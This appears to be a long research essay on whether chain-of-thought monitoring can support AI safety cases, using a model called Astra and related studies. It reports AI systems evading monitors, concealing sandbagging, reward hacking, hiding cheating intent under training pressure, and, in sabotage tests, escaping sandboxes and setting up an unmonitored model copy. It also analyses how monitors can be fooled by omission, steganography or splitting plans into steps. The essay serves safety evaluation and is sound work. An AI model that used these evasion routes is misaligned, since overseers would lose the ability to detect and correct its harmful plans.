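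According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached about 30 minutes within months.

The newsletter Understanding AI cites another independent test, in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. At that ratio, if Fable 5.1 solved half of a set of tasks, Astra would solve about 90%. If Fable 5.1 solved a fifth, Astra would solve about 68%.

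None of these tasks involves sabotage. OpenAI ran a closer test with the decoy service, or honeypot, that Astra had left alone when nobody asked it to attack. This time, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack it and measured, at four levels of reasoning effort, what share of the successful attacks a CoT-only monitor caught. The monitor caught all of them when the instructions didn't mention a monitor. The share fell substantially when OpenAI told Astra that a CoT-only monitor was reading, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. It fell further when OpenAI explicitly instructed Astra to evade the monitor.

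Astra also wrote much less once it knew about the monitor. At the highest reasoning efforts, some successful attacks contained no chain of thought, only tool calls. Astra therefore didn't need written reasoning for at least some of these attacks, and the monitor's perfect record in the first condition must have depended partly on Astra's habit of writing out its reasoning. A developer who ran only that condition would have seen no sign of this weakness.

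A full-context monitor still caught every successful attack, because the actions were highly incriminating on their own. This is good news for monitoring as a whole, but it doesn't support the necessity premise. Relying on incriminating actions also wouldn't help with sandbagging.

The test may understate how much an agent would have to write when acting on its own initiative. OpenAI chose the target and ordered the attack, so Astra didn't have to decide whether to attack or what to look for. However, OpenAI's decision not to offer a setting that turns reasoning off gives little protection, since Astra sometimes wrote no reasoning even at the highest effort settings.

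### Recurrent depth

A change in architecture may explain why Astra can do more without writing. Understanding AI reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means the model passes information from a later layer back to an earlier one and runs the same layers again before it writes a token. A 100-layer model that runs through its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory. Because the model can do more serial computation between tokens, it may need to write less down.

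The effect depends on how often the model loops and whether it still has to write between loops. Running all the layers *k* times before each token multiplies the depth in the earlier formula by *k*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the depth of a recurrent network that carries its hidden state from each token to the next grows as (*L* + *T*) log *D*, so the depth increases with the length of the text. The table compares the designs for 100 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and 100,000 tokens. It leaves out constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms.

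| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 2,900 |
| The same layers, run twice before each token | 5,700 |
| Recurrent network that carries hidden state across tokens | 1,200,000 |

Astra's design seems much closer to the second row than the third. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI also rules out architecture as the cause of Astra's control over its chain of thought, but that doesn't directly explain why the model's no-CoT capability rose.

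Pachocki's comparison doesn't rule out a substantial effect from looping. If it also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol could have half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra twice the depth of GPT-4, which would make Astra four times as deep as its predecessor. Even a fourfold increase would be smaller than the almost ninefold rise in the mathematics horizon, but nobody has established how the horizon changes with depth.

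According to Understanding AI, the lower monitorability may come partly from smarter models naturally writing less, but it also seems to be a by-product of recurrent depth. Critics worry most that a developer that gains from a little looping may use more of it. These critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the 2025 position paper's lead authors. In an open letter, the three said that companies relying on monitorability should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, but the researchers dispute its account.

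A safety case for Astra doesn't depend on the cause, because the developer can measure the model it has, but the cause matters for later models. If looping is responsible, a developer could limit it. If models need less writing because they are more capable, the premise will probably weaken with each generation.

Developers could at least report the depth of an architecture before they train it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure for this purpose. They count an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material and the developer hasn't since added new kinds of output or repurposed the tokens to carry another kind of data. By this measure, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, but designs that carry hidden states through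 a whole text could increase it greatly.

Sheffield and colleagues present the measure as a complement to no-CoT tests. By design, it does not account for ordinary post-training, including reinforcement learning that makes the text hard to read. The estimated depth can also depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* estimates that DiffusionGemma, which refines a block of text over repeated steps, has a depth bound 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Developers can use depth as a warning of a risky design, but Astra's results are a good reason to measure capability as well.

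### Necessary reasoning that looks innocent

OpenAI finds its tests somewhat reassuring because Astra doesn't seem able to hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. OpenAI therefore suggests that the risk of evasion "may be largely bounded to misalignment tasks that don't require CoT". Even if this is right, Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than its predecessor could, so the risk now covers more tasks.

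One objection to this inference is that a task may need written reasoning without needing incriminating reasoning. Suppose the company asks the coding agent to move the billing system to a new server. The agent has to write out which services depend on which, the order in which they must restart, and where each sends its logs, as any careful engineer would. If the agent also plans to stop the logging, these notes already contain the difficult reasoning, and it may need only one unwritten decision about the final configuration. The agent couldn't have carried out the plan without a chain of thought, but the monitor would have found nothing suspicious in it.

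The mathematics side-task test behind OpenAI's inference doesn't address this problem, because its monitor looked for any irrelevant mathematics and the side task had no innocent reason to appear. In the server example, by contrast, the sabotage needs the same information as the assigned work.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* replaces the division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with a more precise scale of four levels, each stricter than the one before.

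| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | It stops the logging service with one command |
| 1 | The task, but not necessarily the part the monitor is looking for | It needs notes to move the server, but not to decide to drop the logs |
| 2 | The part the monitor is looking for, though perhaps only as a slight influence on other reasoning | A bias against logging affects many small design choices |
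| 3.*m* | At least *m* consecutive passes devoted mainly to that part | It has to work out how to get around an unfamiliar permission system |

The researchers found monitoring failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. In one experiment, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain of thought, so it could not have settled on that answer in advance. They then removed facts from the record one at a time and checked how often the model still got the diagnosis right. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a question about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

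To find out where the influence came in, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without seeing the fact, and added the fact only after the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine question. So most of the influence passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

An unstated influence on a diagnosis isn't a sabotage plan, and the study used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. The result is most relevant to sabotage by bias, such as when an agent consistently chooses slightly worse logging settings. A deliberate plan with many steps is closer to level 3.*m*, where the researchers expect the chain of thought to become monitorable if *m* is large enough. Their hypothesis makes exceptions for illegible reasoning, for training that puts direct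 pressure on the text, and for models with strong control over their chains of thought. Astra may well fall under the last exception, given its controllability scores.

The objection also changes how a developer should estimate *n*, the share of plans that need no revealing reasoning. A no-CoT test can identify only the plans that need no written reasoning at all. Call their share *n*₀, and let *d* be the share of the remaining plans for which innocent-looking notes are enough. Then

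$$
n = n_0 + (1 - n_0)\,d
$$

If *n*₀ is 0.10, as in the earlier example, and *d* is 0.30, a value invented for illustration, then *n* is 0.37. With every other rate unchanged, the chance that a harmful plan gets through rises from 11.4% to about 18.4%.

The objection is weaker when the agent's job is narrow. An agent that only fixes billing calculations has no good reason to write about where the logs go, and a monitor given the assignment could flag any mention of the subject. A full-context monitor can also compare the notes with the final configuration and detect that one service is missing. Agents that maintain infrastructure pose the greatest difficulty, because planning an outage and preventing one require much of the same knowledge.

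### Splitting a long plan into short steps

A longer plan gives the agent more to track, which should make written reasoning more necessary. But the agent doesn't have to hold the whole plan in one pass, because it sees new files and command outputs after each action. If these make the next step obvious, a single pass may be enough to choose it. The honeypot attacks that consisted only of tool calls may have worked this way.

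Some plans are harder to split. If the agent has to choose an account on Monday so that an audit on Friday finds nothing, the choice depends on consequences several steps later. Working those out may take more serial computation than one forward pass allows, and the agent must then store the result. It may be able to use a file or a setting, but otherwise it has to write the result in its reasoning.

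Splitting a plan into steps also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which would take a person half an hour, and the agent gets each step right half the time without written reasoning. Astra's mathematics horizon would imply roughly that rate if it carried over to sabotage, which nobody has shown. With one attempt per step, the whole plan would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

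The picture changes if a failed step does no harm and the agent can try again. It then needs 20 attempts on average. Say that a monitor reading only actions catches each attempt with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that the agent eventually completes one step undetected is

$$
\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.82
$$

and for all ten steps it is about 13%. If the agent had GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon and *β* were 1, it would get each step right only about 11% of the time, and its chance of finishing the plan undetected would be about 0.08%.

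The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a developer can make splitting less effective even if it can't reduce the model's no-CoT capability. The agent here depends on failing without being noticed. If every refused command raised an alert, or if the company limited how often the agent could retry, splitting would lose most of its advantage.

### The premise a safety case needs

It is therefore not enough to show that a model needs written reasoning for hard tasks. For each plan that the developer wants the chain of thought to expose, the developer has to show that the agent would fail if it wrote nothing that revealed the plan, even if it could write anything else, use its tools and try again. This has to hold with the permissions, reasoning effort and documents the agent would have in deployment. The documents matter because instructions in the company's files could replace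 much of the reasoning that the monitor was supposed to catch.

No-CoT tests on the harmful tasks themselves are a sensible start. If the coding agent can disable logging without writing anything, the premise that harmful plans require written reasoning is false for that act. If the agent fails, it might still succeed by writing innocent-looking notes, so the developer needs to test that too.

Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain of thought to see whether the result changes. Researchers could adapt this by letting the agent reason freely, deleting each passage that reveals the side task before the agent continues, and checking whether the sabotage still succeeds. Suppose the sabotage succeeds in 150 of 200 runs with the reasoning intact, in 10 with no reasoning, and in 90 with only the revealing passages deleted. The no-CoT test would suggest that 140 of the 150 successes depended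 on written reasoning, while the deletion test would suggest that only 60 depended on reasoning that reveals the plan.

The deployed monitor should choose which passages to delete, since any incriminating passage it overlooks in the test could also get past it in use. The method is still crude because gaps in the text might confuse the agent and make it fail even if it didn't need the deleted content, which would make the premise look stronger than it is. Deleting harmless passages of similar length in a control group would show how much the gaps alone impair the agent.

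These tests also have to be repeated for every new model, with a wide margin for improvement, because Astra overtook the forecasts so quickly. The honeypot runs are already a counterexample, for at least one short attack, to the premise that harmful plans require written reasoning. For longer plans, OpenAI's results leave the premise plausible when the sabotage needs its own reasoning, but not when the notes for ordinary work would be enough to carry it out.

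## No encoded reasoning: whether the written text can be read

Suppose the coding agent does have to write out how it will get around an unfamiliar permission system. The monitor can catch the plan only if it can tell from the text what the agent is working out. It can't if the reasoning is encoded, meaning that the model reasons through the tokens it writes in a way that a reader of those tokens doesn't recognise. In the earlier formula, *e* is the share of such plans in which the reasoning is encoded.

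### Three forms and their lookalikes

Schulz builds on a taxonomy by Rauno Arike and colleagues and distinguishes three forms of encoded reasoning, which he believes cover every possibility. In linguistic drift, the model's language moves away from ordinary English until it reads like a foreign language. In steganography, the text reads normally, but the model encodes extra meaning in details that look arbitrary. In alien reasoning, the model thinks in concepts that people don't have, so a reader may know every word and still not understand the text, like a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics.

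A monitor can also miss a plan when the model has encoded none of its reasoning. In the table's harmless example, the agent decides to run a backup at two in the morning.

| What happens | What the agent writes | Is the reasoning in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic drift | "bk quiet-two, no clash vantage" | Yes, in a private dialect |
| Steganography | A normal note about file names, whose wording also stores the hour | Yes, under another meaning |
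| Alien reasoning | A derivation of the hour from a notion of "load" that no engineer uses | Yes, in unfamiliar concepts |
| No text | Nothing | No |
| Omission | A note about file names that leaves out the backup | No |
| Euphemism | "I'll tidy up the schedule" | Yes, but understated |

A better reader or a translation model might recover encoded reasoning, but neither can recover reasoning the agent never wrote down. Euphemism is the easiest to deal with because the words are plain and the monitor only has to take them more seriously.

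OpenAI found mild euphemism in Astra's shorter chains of thought on Impossible Coding Tasks. Astra's reasoning often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was more open about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the gap between the models on these tasks to the monitor's threshold for suspicion, and doesn't take Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

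Omission can look a lot like steganography. In one controllability test, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra described a quiet room and still gave the right answer. The question only required Astra to recall a name, so there was probably no reasoning to hide, even though the description looks like a cover for hidden reasoning.

### What a stress test can detect

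When a monitor misses a side task that the agent completed, the score doesn't show which row of the table explains the miss. Researchers can attribute it to encoded reasoning only if they know the agent could not have done the task without written reasoning, and a careful reader has looked for that reasoning in the text and not found it.

A test with those additions can detect steganography, which otherwise leaves no trace. It can also detect linguistic drift, but developers can look for drift in ordinary runs, because it is visible to anyone who reads the text and may develop without the model hiding anything. Schulz cites evaluations of OpenAI's o3 which found that its chain of thought used familiar words in such unusual ways that they formed a dialect.

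Stress tests are least suited to alien reasoning. Schulz expects alien reasoning only in very capable models, when human concepts limit what they can do. Researchers mostly set side tasks whose solutions they understand. A model that solves those tasks by familiar methods might use other methods on problems that no person can solve.

Another kind of test doesn't need a monitor. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an evaluation in which researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the model had stored information in the exact wording of its reasoning, the paraphrase should have destroyed some of it and the model should have solved fewer problems. Its performance did not drop, and Anthropic concludes that in mathematics the model doesn't use its reasoning text in ways people can't read.

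This is good evidence against steganography in that domain, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the hidden message. It is weaker evidence against drift, since a paraphraser that copied an odd phrase without understanding it would leave the information intact. Ordinary mathematics problems also give a model no reason to hide its reasoning, so the result is better evidence of what the model normally does than of what it could do if instructed to hide its reasoning.

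### Astra's mathematics side tasks

For Astra, OpenAI built a test in which the model did have such orders. The main tasks were software engineering problems from the Expert-SWE benchmark. The side tasks were mathematics problems from an internal benchmark, and the model had to solve each one and put the numeric answer in its code without a monitor detecting it. OpenAI kept only problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, so that the model would need its chain of thought. OpenAI tracked evasion separately for the chain of thought and for the actions, since a model might also reveal the side task by using its tools for the calculations.

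Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could both solve the side tasks and evade the monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it usually solved when given them alone. Hiding its work may have prevented the reasoning it needed, but doing two tasks at once could also explain the failures. Astra solved these problems, but a full-context monitor looking for reasoning about any "irrelevant math task" always detected its reasoning.

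The choice of problems makes this the most direct evidence available for the premise. In the honeypot test, Astra sometimes got past a CoT-only monitor by writing nothing, so OpenAI learned little about whether it could disguise what it did write. Astra can't do that on a problem that needs a thousand tokens of working, because it has to write the working somewhere. The tool calls were monitored too, so if Astra had solved the problems undetected, the most likely explanation would have been that it encoded its reasoning.

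Even so, Astra may normally use more tokens on a problem than it needs. Its no-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics is about half an hour, so it might have been able to solve some of the easier problems while writing very little. The monitor still caught it on those problems, so Astra may not have been trying hard to avoid detection.

The perfect detection rate was also achieved by a full-context monitor, which could see the answer in the code as well as the reasoning. Detections based on the code or tool calls are not evidence that the monitor could read the chain of thought. The strength of the "always" claim depends on the number of cases. With 100 independent cases and no misses, for example, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 3%.

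### From one test to a general inability

In the overview of the system card, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning. In the section on monitorability, it makes the stronger claim that its evaluations indicate Astra "is not able" to reason in this way.

One reason to doubt the stronger statement is that OpenAI told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a deployed monitor has to watch for many kinds of harm at once. This is a serious problem for estimating recall in deployment, but much less of one for deciding whether the reasoning was encoded. If Astra had hidden its working inside remarks about software, even a monitor told to look for mathematics would have found none to flag, so giving the monitor every advantage is a sensible way to test whether the reasoning is readable at all. The instructions do make false alarms more likely, because software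 work involves innocent calculations too. To rule out a monitor that flags nearly everything, one would want its false-positive rate on runs without a side task.

Mathematics is also only one domain, and it may be unusually hard to disguise. A six-digit intermediate result contains about 20 bits (log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 19.9), and one wrong digit can ruin the answer. If a model could hide one bit in every ten words, it would need about 200 words of cover text to hide that number. But a saboteur choosing between two nights for a shutdown needs to store only one bit. Astra's failure on long problems therefore doesn't rule out that it could leave itself a very short hidden reminder.

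However, a short reminder has limited use because it can only store a decision the agent has already reached. The agent would still have to choose the night within a single forward pass or reason about it in readable text. The mathematics result is therefore most relevant to plans that need long and exact working, and OpenAI's more careful wording reflects this. OpenAI thinks Astra is unlikely to be able to carry out *complex* misaligned reasoning, of the kind that needs a chain of thought, without its monitors detecting it. Side tasks in scheduling, or in planning around an audit, would show whether the mathematics result holds in other domains.

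Finally, Astra may not have tried to encode its reasoning. It could have deliberately let the monitor catch it, as in the sandbagging discussed earlier. The best argument against this is that Astra did conceal its sandbagging when OpenAI told it to. A model protecting its reputation would have had to reveal that it could conceal sandbagging while hiding that it could encode its reasoning. It seems more likely that Astra simply couldn't encode it.

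That reply is weaker against the objection that the model made only a half-hearted effort. Astra solved problems that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which could mean that Astra put the mathematics ahead of avoiding detection. OpenAI describes telling the model to avoid detection but doesn't describe giving it advice or practice, so the model had too little help by Schulz's standard for wide deployment. Anthropic points out another reason its own tests of covert reasoning may be too hard. The secret is in the prompt, and a model may be more likely to repeat something it has just read than to reveal a goal it never put into words. The same concern applies to OpenAI's tests with mathematics problems.

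For a safety case, the test is good evidence that Astra doesn't readily encode long calculations on request. It is weaker evidence about short hidden messages, and it doesn't show what Astra could learn to do with practice.

### Compressed and unclear text

Text can also become hard to read when the model isn't trying to hide anything. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand its raw reasoning, but it uses unclear phrases more often. UK AISI expects that some of these phrases would make sense with the right context, such as the levels OpenAI uses to classify cybersecurity requests, but that others would not.

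Unclear phrases weaken the premise because the monitor must either flag or ignore each one. Suppose the coding agent runs 10,000 sessions a day and 3% contain a phrase the monitor can't interpret. If the monitor flags them all, staff have 300 extra sessions to review every day. If it ignores them, it will miss any plan whose decisive step is in such a phrase. If 5% of harmful plans are missed this way, recall from the chain of thought can't exceed 95%, even though the agent never tried to hide anything. Frequent odd phrases would also make any deliberate encoding harder to notice.

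How legible the text is depends partly on the reader. OpenAI's own monitor could have a glossary of the company's internal terms, which an outside evaluator may lack, so Astra's reasoning may be somewhat more legible to OpenAI than it was to UK AISI. A glossary would not help with phrases that are unclear even in context.

UK AISI analysed reasoning from single turns only, but it has preliminary evidence that reasoning is less legible in later turns. This matters more for a coding agent, which may work through dozens of turns in one session. If legibility does fall over a session, a monitor tested on the opening turns will seem better than it is.

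### How training can make reasoning unreadable

Reinforcement learning usually doesn't reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable, so that reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. Schulz sees two limits on this drift. The model already needs human language for its answers, so developing a second language is inefficient. Developers also typically penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. But that penalty applies to wording, so it might encourage steganography, where the model writes normal sentences but uses them to mean something else.

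Developers also have a reason to reward short chains of thought, because long ones are expensive. A model rewarded for brevity may develop a shorthand that nobody else can follow. Astra's compressed style is consistent with this, but UK AISI's findings don't establish what caused it.

A developer can do more damage by grading the content of the reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in March 2025, using models that had learned to cheat for a higher training score (reward hacking). According to OpenAI's summary, the models often stated plainly that they meant to cheat, and a second language model could flag it. When the researchers applied strong supervision directly to the chain of thought, the models could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. Schulz adds that the supervision also improved performance and suppressed some of the unwanted behaviour, so a developer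 looking only at those benefits might think the method had worked.

A model can omit a statement of its intent without encoding its reasoning. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that training against the chain of thought mostly causes this kind of omission. He thinks it changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to reason in writing, and does less to help the model reason without showing it. If he is right, the main damage is to monitoring that relies on the model's habit of reasoning openly.

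There are exceptions. Emmons and colleagues found that, with enough training against a monitor, models also learned to evade it on tasks that needed written reasoning. Schulz also cites experiments by Skaf and colleagues, in which models penalised for particular strings learned to encode more than those strings. He suspects that the form of encoding depends on what the monitor penalises. Penalties on certain topics might lead the model to invent new terms for them, while penalties on anything suspicious or incomprehensible would push it towards steganography.

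The pressure can also be indirect. In July 2025 Luke Marks and colleagues reported that penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output could also suppress mentions of cheating in its chain of thought, while the cheating continued. They call this feedback spillover and give two mechanisms. The output follows from the reasoning, so reasoning that doesn't mention cheating makes a clean output more likely. And because the same weights produce both, a habit learned in the output can carry over to the reasoning. Schulz says it is unclear whether spillover could lead to encoded reasoning as well as omission.

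A model can even inherit the effects of pressure on its predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest of these models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies disclosed in 2026 that they had graded chains of thought by mistake. In April, Anthropic reported a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score how good a response seems. The affected episodes involved office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude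 Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's opaque reasoning or its ability to keep secrets. The paraphrase test is reassuring for mathematics. On SHADE-Arena, a test with secret side tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for previous models. This difference doesn't establish what the error did, because Mythos Preview differs from earlier models in many ways and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, also had the error.

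Redwood Research points to two earlier exposures at Anthropic. One affected less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have come from unclear priorities within the company. Between the two, Anthropic (2025) stated in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. None of the disclosures concerns Opus 4.5, but they show that a developer can break such a policy without noticing.

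OpenAI followed with its own disclosure in May. It had built a system to detect CoT grading automatically, scanned its past training runs, and found that some of the language models that scored those runs had been able to read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories.

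OpenAI concluded that substantial harm to monitorability was unlikely. Graders' scores showed no easily measured effect from seeing the chain of thought, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the monitorability score unaffected. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced that score and had warned that monitorability might be fragile under different training procedures.

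Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is a possible narrow effect that neither measurement would detect. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader marked it down only for those. The average score would hardly move, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire. Redwood Research puts the chance that the grading suppressed concerning statements of this kind at roughly 3%.

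Even then, the model would probably reveal a damaging plan in its reasoning while carrying it out. This kind of loss therefore weakens a trustworthiness argument, in which testers search the reasoning for bad tendencies, more than it weakens a control argument. The loss could also spread to later models if the developer trained them on this model's outputs.

### Training history in the safety case

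A stress test samples a model's behavior under a few conditions, and training history helps a reviewer judge how likely the model was to have learned concealment. In the earlier Bayesian example, a model that can evade the monitor but may sandbag passes 50% of the time, and one that can't evade it passes 95% of the time. If a clean training record puts the prior chance that the model can evade the monitor at 5%, a pass lowers it to about 2.7%. If the developer graded many chains of thought and the prior is 40%, a pass lowers it to about 26%.

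The history has to record what happened, since a statement of policy would not have revealed either company's mistake. It should list which graders could see the reasoning, in what share of episodes and at what stage, along with any length penalty and any earlier models whose transcripts were used in training. Redwood Research suggests low-effort ways to check it. Someone could read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance of including at least one is 99.98% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). If 0.01% are affected, the chance is only about 1%, so rare errors need an automated check. One option is to alter the chain of thought, leave the rest of the episode unchanged, and see whether the reward changes.

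OpenAI is confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out that grading the outputs also affected the reasoning, or that Astra inherited such effects from earlier models.

Once a developer knows that some pressure occurred, it needs to know whether there was enough to matter. Redwood Research suggests a rough way to calculate this, on the assumption that weak pressure over many episodes has the same effect as strong pressure over few. If *N* is the number of training episodes, *f* the share in which the grader saw the reasoning, and *s* the variation in reward due to the reasoning as a fraction of all variation in reward (both measured as standard deviations), the equivalent number of fully graded episodes is

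$$
N_{\text{eq}} = N \times f \times s
$$

If *N* is 10 million, *f* is 1.5% and *s* is 1%, the training was equivalent to 1,500 fully graded episodes. If researchers running a stress test needed 20,000 such episodes to teach a copy of the model to evade the monitor, the developer would seem to have a comfortable margin. But if *s* were 20%, the equivalent would be 30,000 episodes and the margin would be gone.

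OpenAI's evidence limits how large *s* could be but doesn't measure it precisely, and the scale of its training is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI plausibly used so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it would exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. The assumption that pressure adds up in this simple way is also untested at that scale.

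There is also no single threshold to compare the result with. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately graded chains of thought, and all but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. The grading did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but expects others to change at different speeds. A model might stop mentioning a rare bad motive long before its tone changed, and learning to encode a long calculation could take far more training than either. Schulz's open problem of comparing pressure in training with pressure in a test therefore has to be solved separately for each kind of concealment. It probably also has to be solved again for each new model, since a more capable one may need fewer episodes to learn the same thing.

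## From the tested monitor to the deployed one

Suppose the coding agent's reasoning is readable, and the monitor in the stress test caught the agent every time it disabled the logging service. That result applies to this combination of model and monitor. The monitor the company runs on its everyday traffic may differ from the tested one in several ways.

- Its prompt may ask about any harmful behaviour instead of sabotage in particular.
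- It may read only the agent's actions, or only part of a long session.
- It may need much stronger evidence before it raises an alert.
- To save money, the company may run it on a cheaper model, or on a sample of sessions.
- It may get summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text.
- A verdict ends the test, but in deployment a person has to read the alert and act on it.

### How much the monitor matters

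METR's finding that evasion depends partly on the relative abilities of agent and monitor suggests that a cheaper monitor would do worse. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a post OpenAI published on 29 October, reports that OpenAI's own monitors caught significantly more cases when running on GPT-5.6 Sol than on its sibling models Terra and Luna. Part of the gap arose because OpenAI had optimised the prompt for Sol. A company that switches to a cheaper model and keeps the old prompt may therefore lose recall both because the new model is weaker and because the prompt was written for a different one.

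The wording of the question matters too. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small CoT monitor to look for whatever behaviour the user names in the prompt, and compared it with larger general-purpose models. They asked each monitor a specific version of the question, about one action or cue, and a broad version, about a type of behaviour. The scores below are g-mean² multiplied by 100.

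| Monitor | Reward hacking, specific | Reward hacking, broad | Sabotage, specific | Sabotage, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.4 | 57.6 | 44.6 | 51.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 34.4 | 5.9 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 40.6 | 2.8 | 91.6 | 77.1 |
| OwlSight | 18.0 | 40.9 | 85.5 | 66.1 |

No prompt wording is best for every monitor. The broad question helped Luna find reward hacking but made Qwen3.8-Flash almost useless at finding it. So a developer can't assume that a monitor which passed with a prompt about sabotage will do as well with a general prompt.

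OwlSight averaged 69.6 with specific questions and 66.8 with broad ones across 11 kinds of behaviour. Yan and colleagues report that it remains robust when the chain of thought is compressed or obfuscated. This is encouraging because Astra's style is so compressed, but a robust score can still be modest. If recall and the true-negative rate were equal, 69.6 would mean about 83% for each, so the monitor would miss about one in six harmful runs and wrongly flag about one in six harmless ones.

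### Astra's two sabotage evaluations

OpenAI's sabotage evaluations of Astra are unusually useful here because they compare several monitors. In OAI-repo Sabotage v2, described earlier, the model works on partly finished coding sessions and secretly tampers with simulated OpenAI services. The other test, Sneaky Sandbox Escape, uses 40 coding tasks and 10 deliberately vulnerable sandboxes. Its side task is to escape the inner sandbox and disable a test monitoring process elsewhere in the same isolated virtual machine. Each test has one version with step-by-step instructions for the side task and one without.

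OpenAI found Astra substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a CoT-only monitor in OAI-repo Sabotage v2, particularly with step-by-step instructions and at lower reasoning effort. This fits the necessity premise, since a model that already has the steps has less to work out in writing. In Sneaky Sandbox Escape, however, Astra evaded the CoT-only monitor even without instructions, again mostly at lower effort. OpenAI thinks Astra still has some tendency to reveal the side task when it writes more.

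Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at every matched reasoning budget in OAI-repo Sabotage v2. But in the guided runs where it completed the sabotage and evaded the CoT-only monitor, its average chain of thought got longer as the budget rose. Some of these evasions therefore probably involved a fair amount of text that didn't reveal the sabotage, and a rule that flagged every very short chain of thought would miss them.

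Monitors that could see actions did much better. In OAI-repo Sabotage v2, the evasion rate was close to zero against a full-context monitor that OpenAI built for the test and set for high recall. OpenAI does show one run in which this monitor failed to flag Astra setting up an unmonitored copy of a model. In Sneaky Sandbox Escape, OpenAI saw no successful evasion of full-context monitoring.

OpenAI also ran its production monitoring system on OAI-repo Sabotage v2. This system gives each issue a priority. The highest, P0, pages the security team, and lower priorities get less urgent attention. Astra had some success at avoiding a P0. OpenAI calls this its most risk-averse definition of evasion, because a run counts as an evasion even if the system flags it at a lower priority. Astra's successes therefore include runs that someone might have looked at later.

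The two full-context results measure different things. OpenAI uses the high-recall monitor, with little concern for false alarms, as a proxy for whether a reasonable monitor could detect the sabotage. A near-zero evasion rate shows that the record almost always contained evidence of the sabotage. The P0 result is closer to what a safety case needs, which is how often the deployed system would have led someone to act.

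### Alerts at production scale

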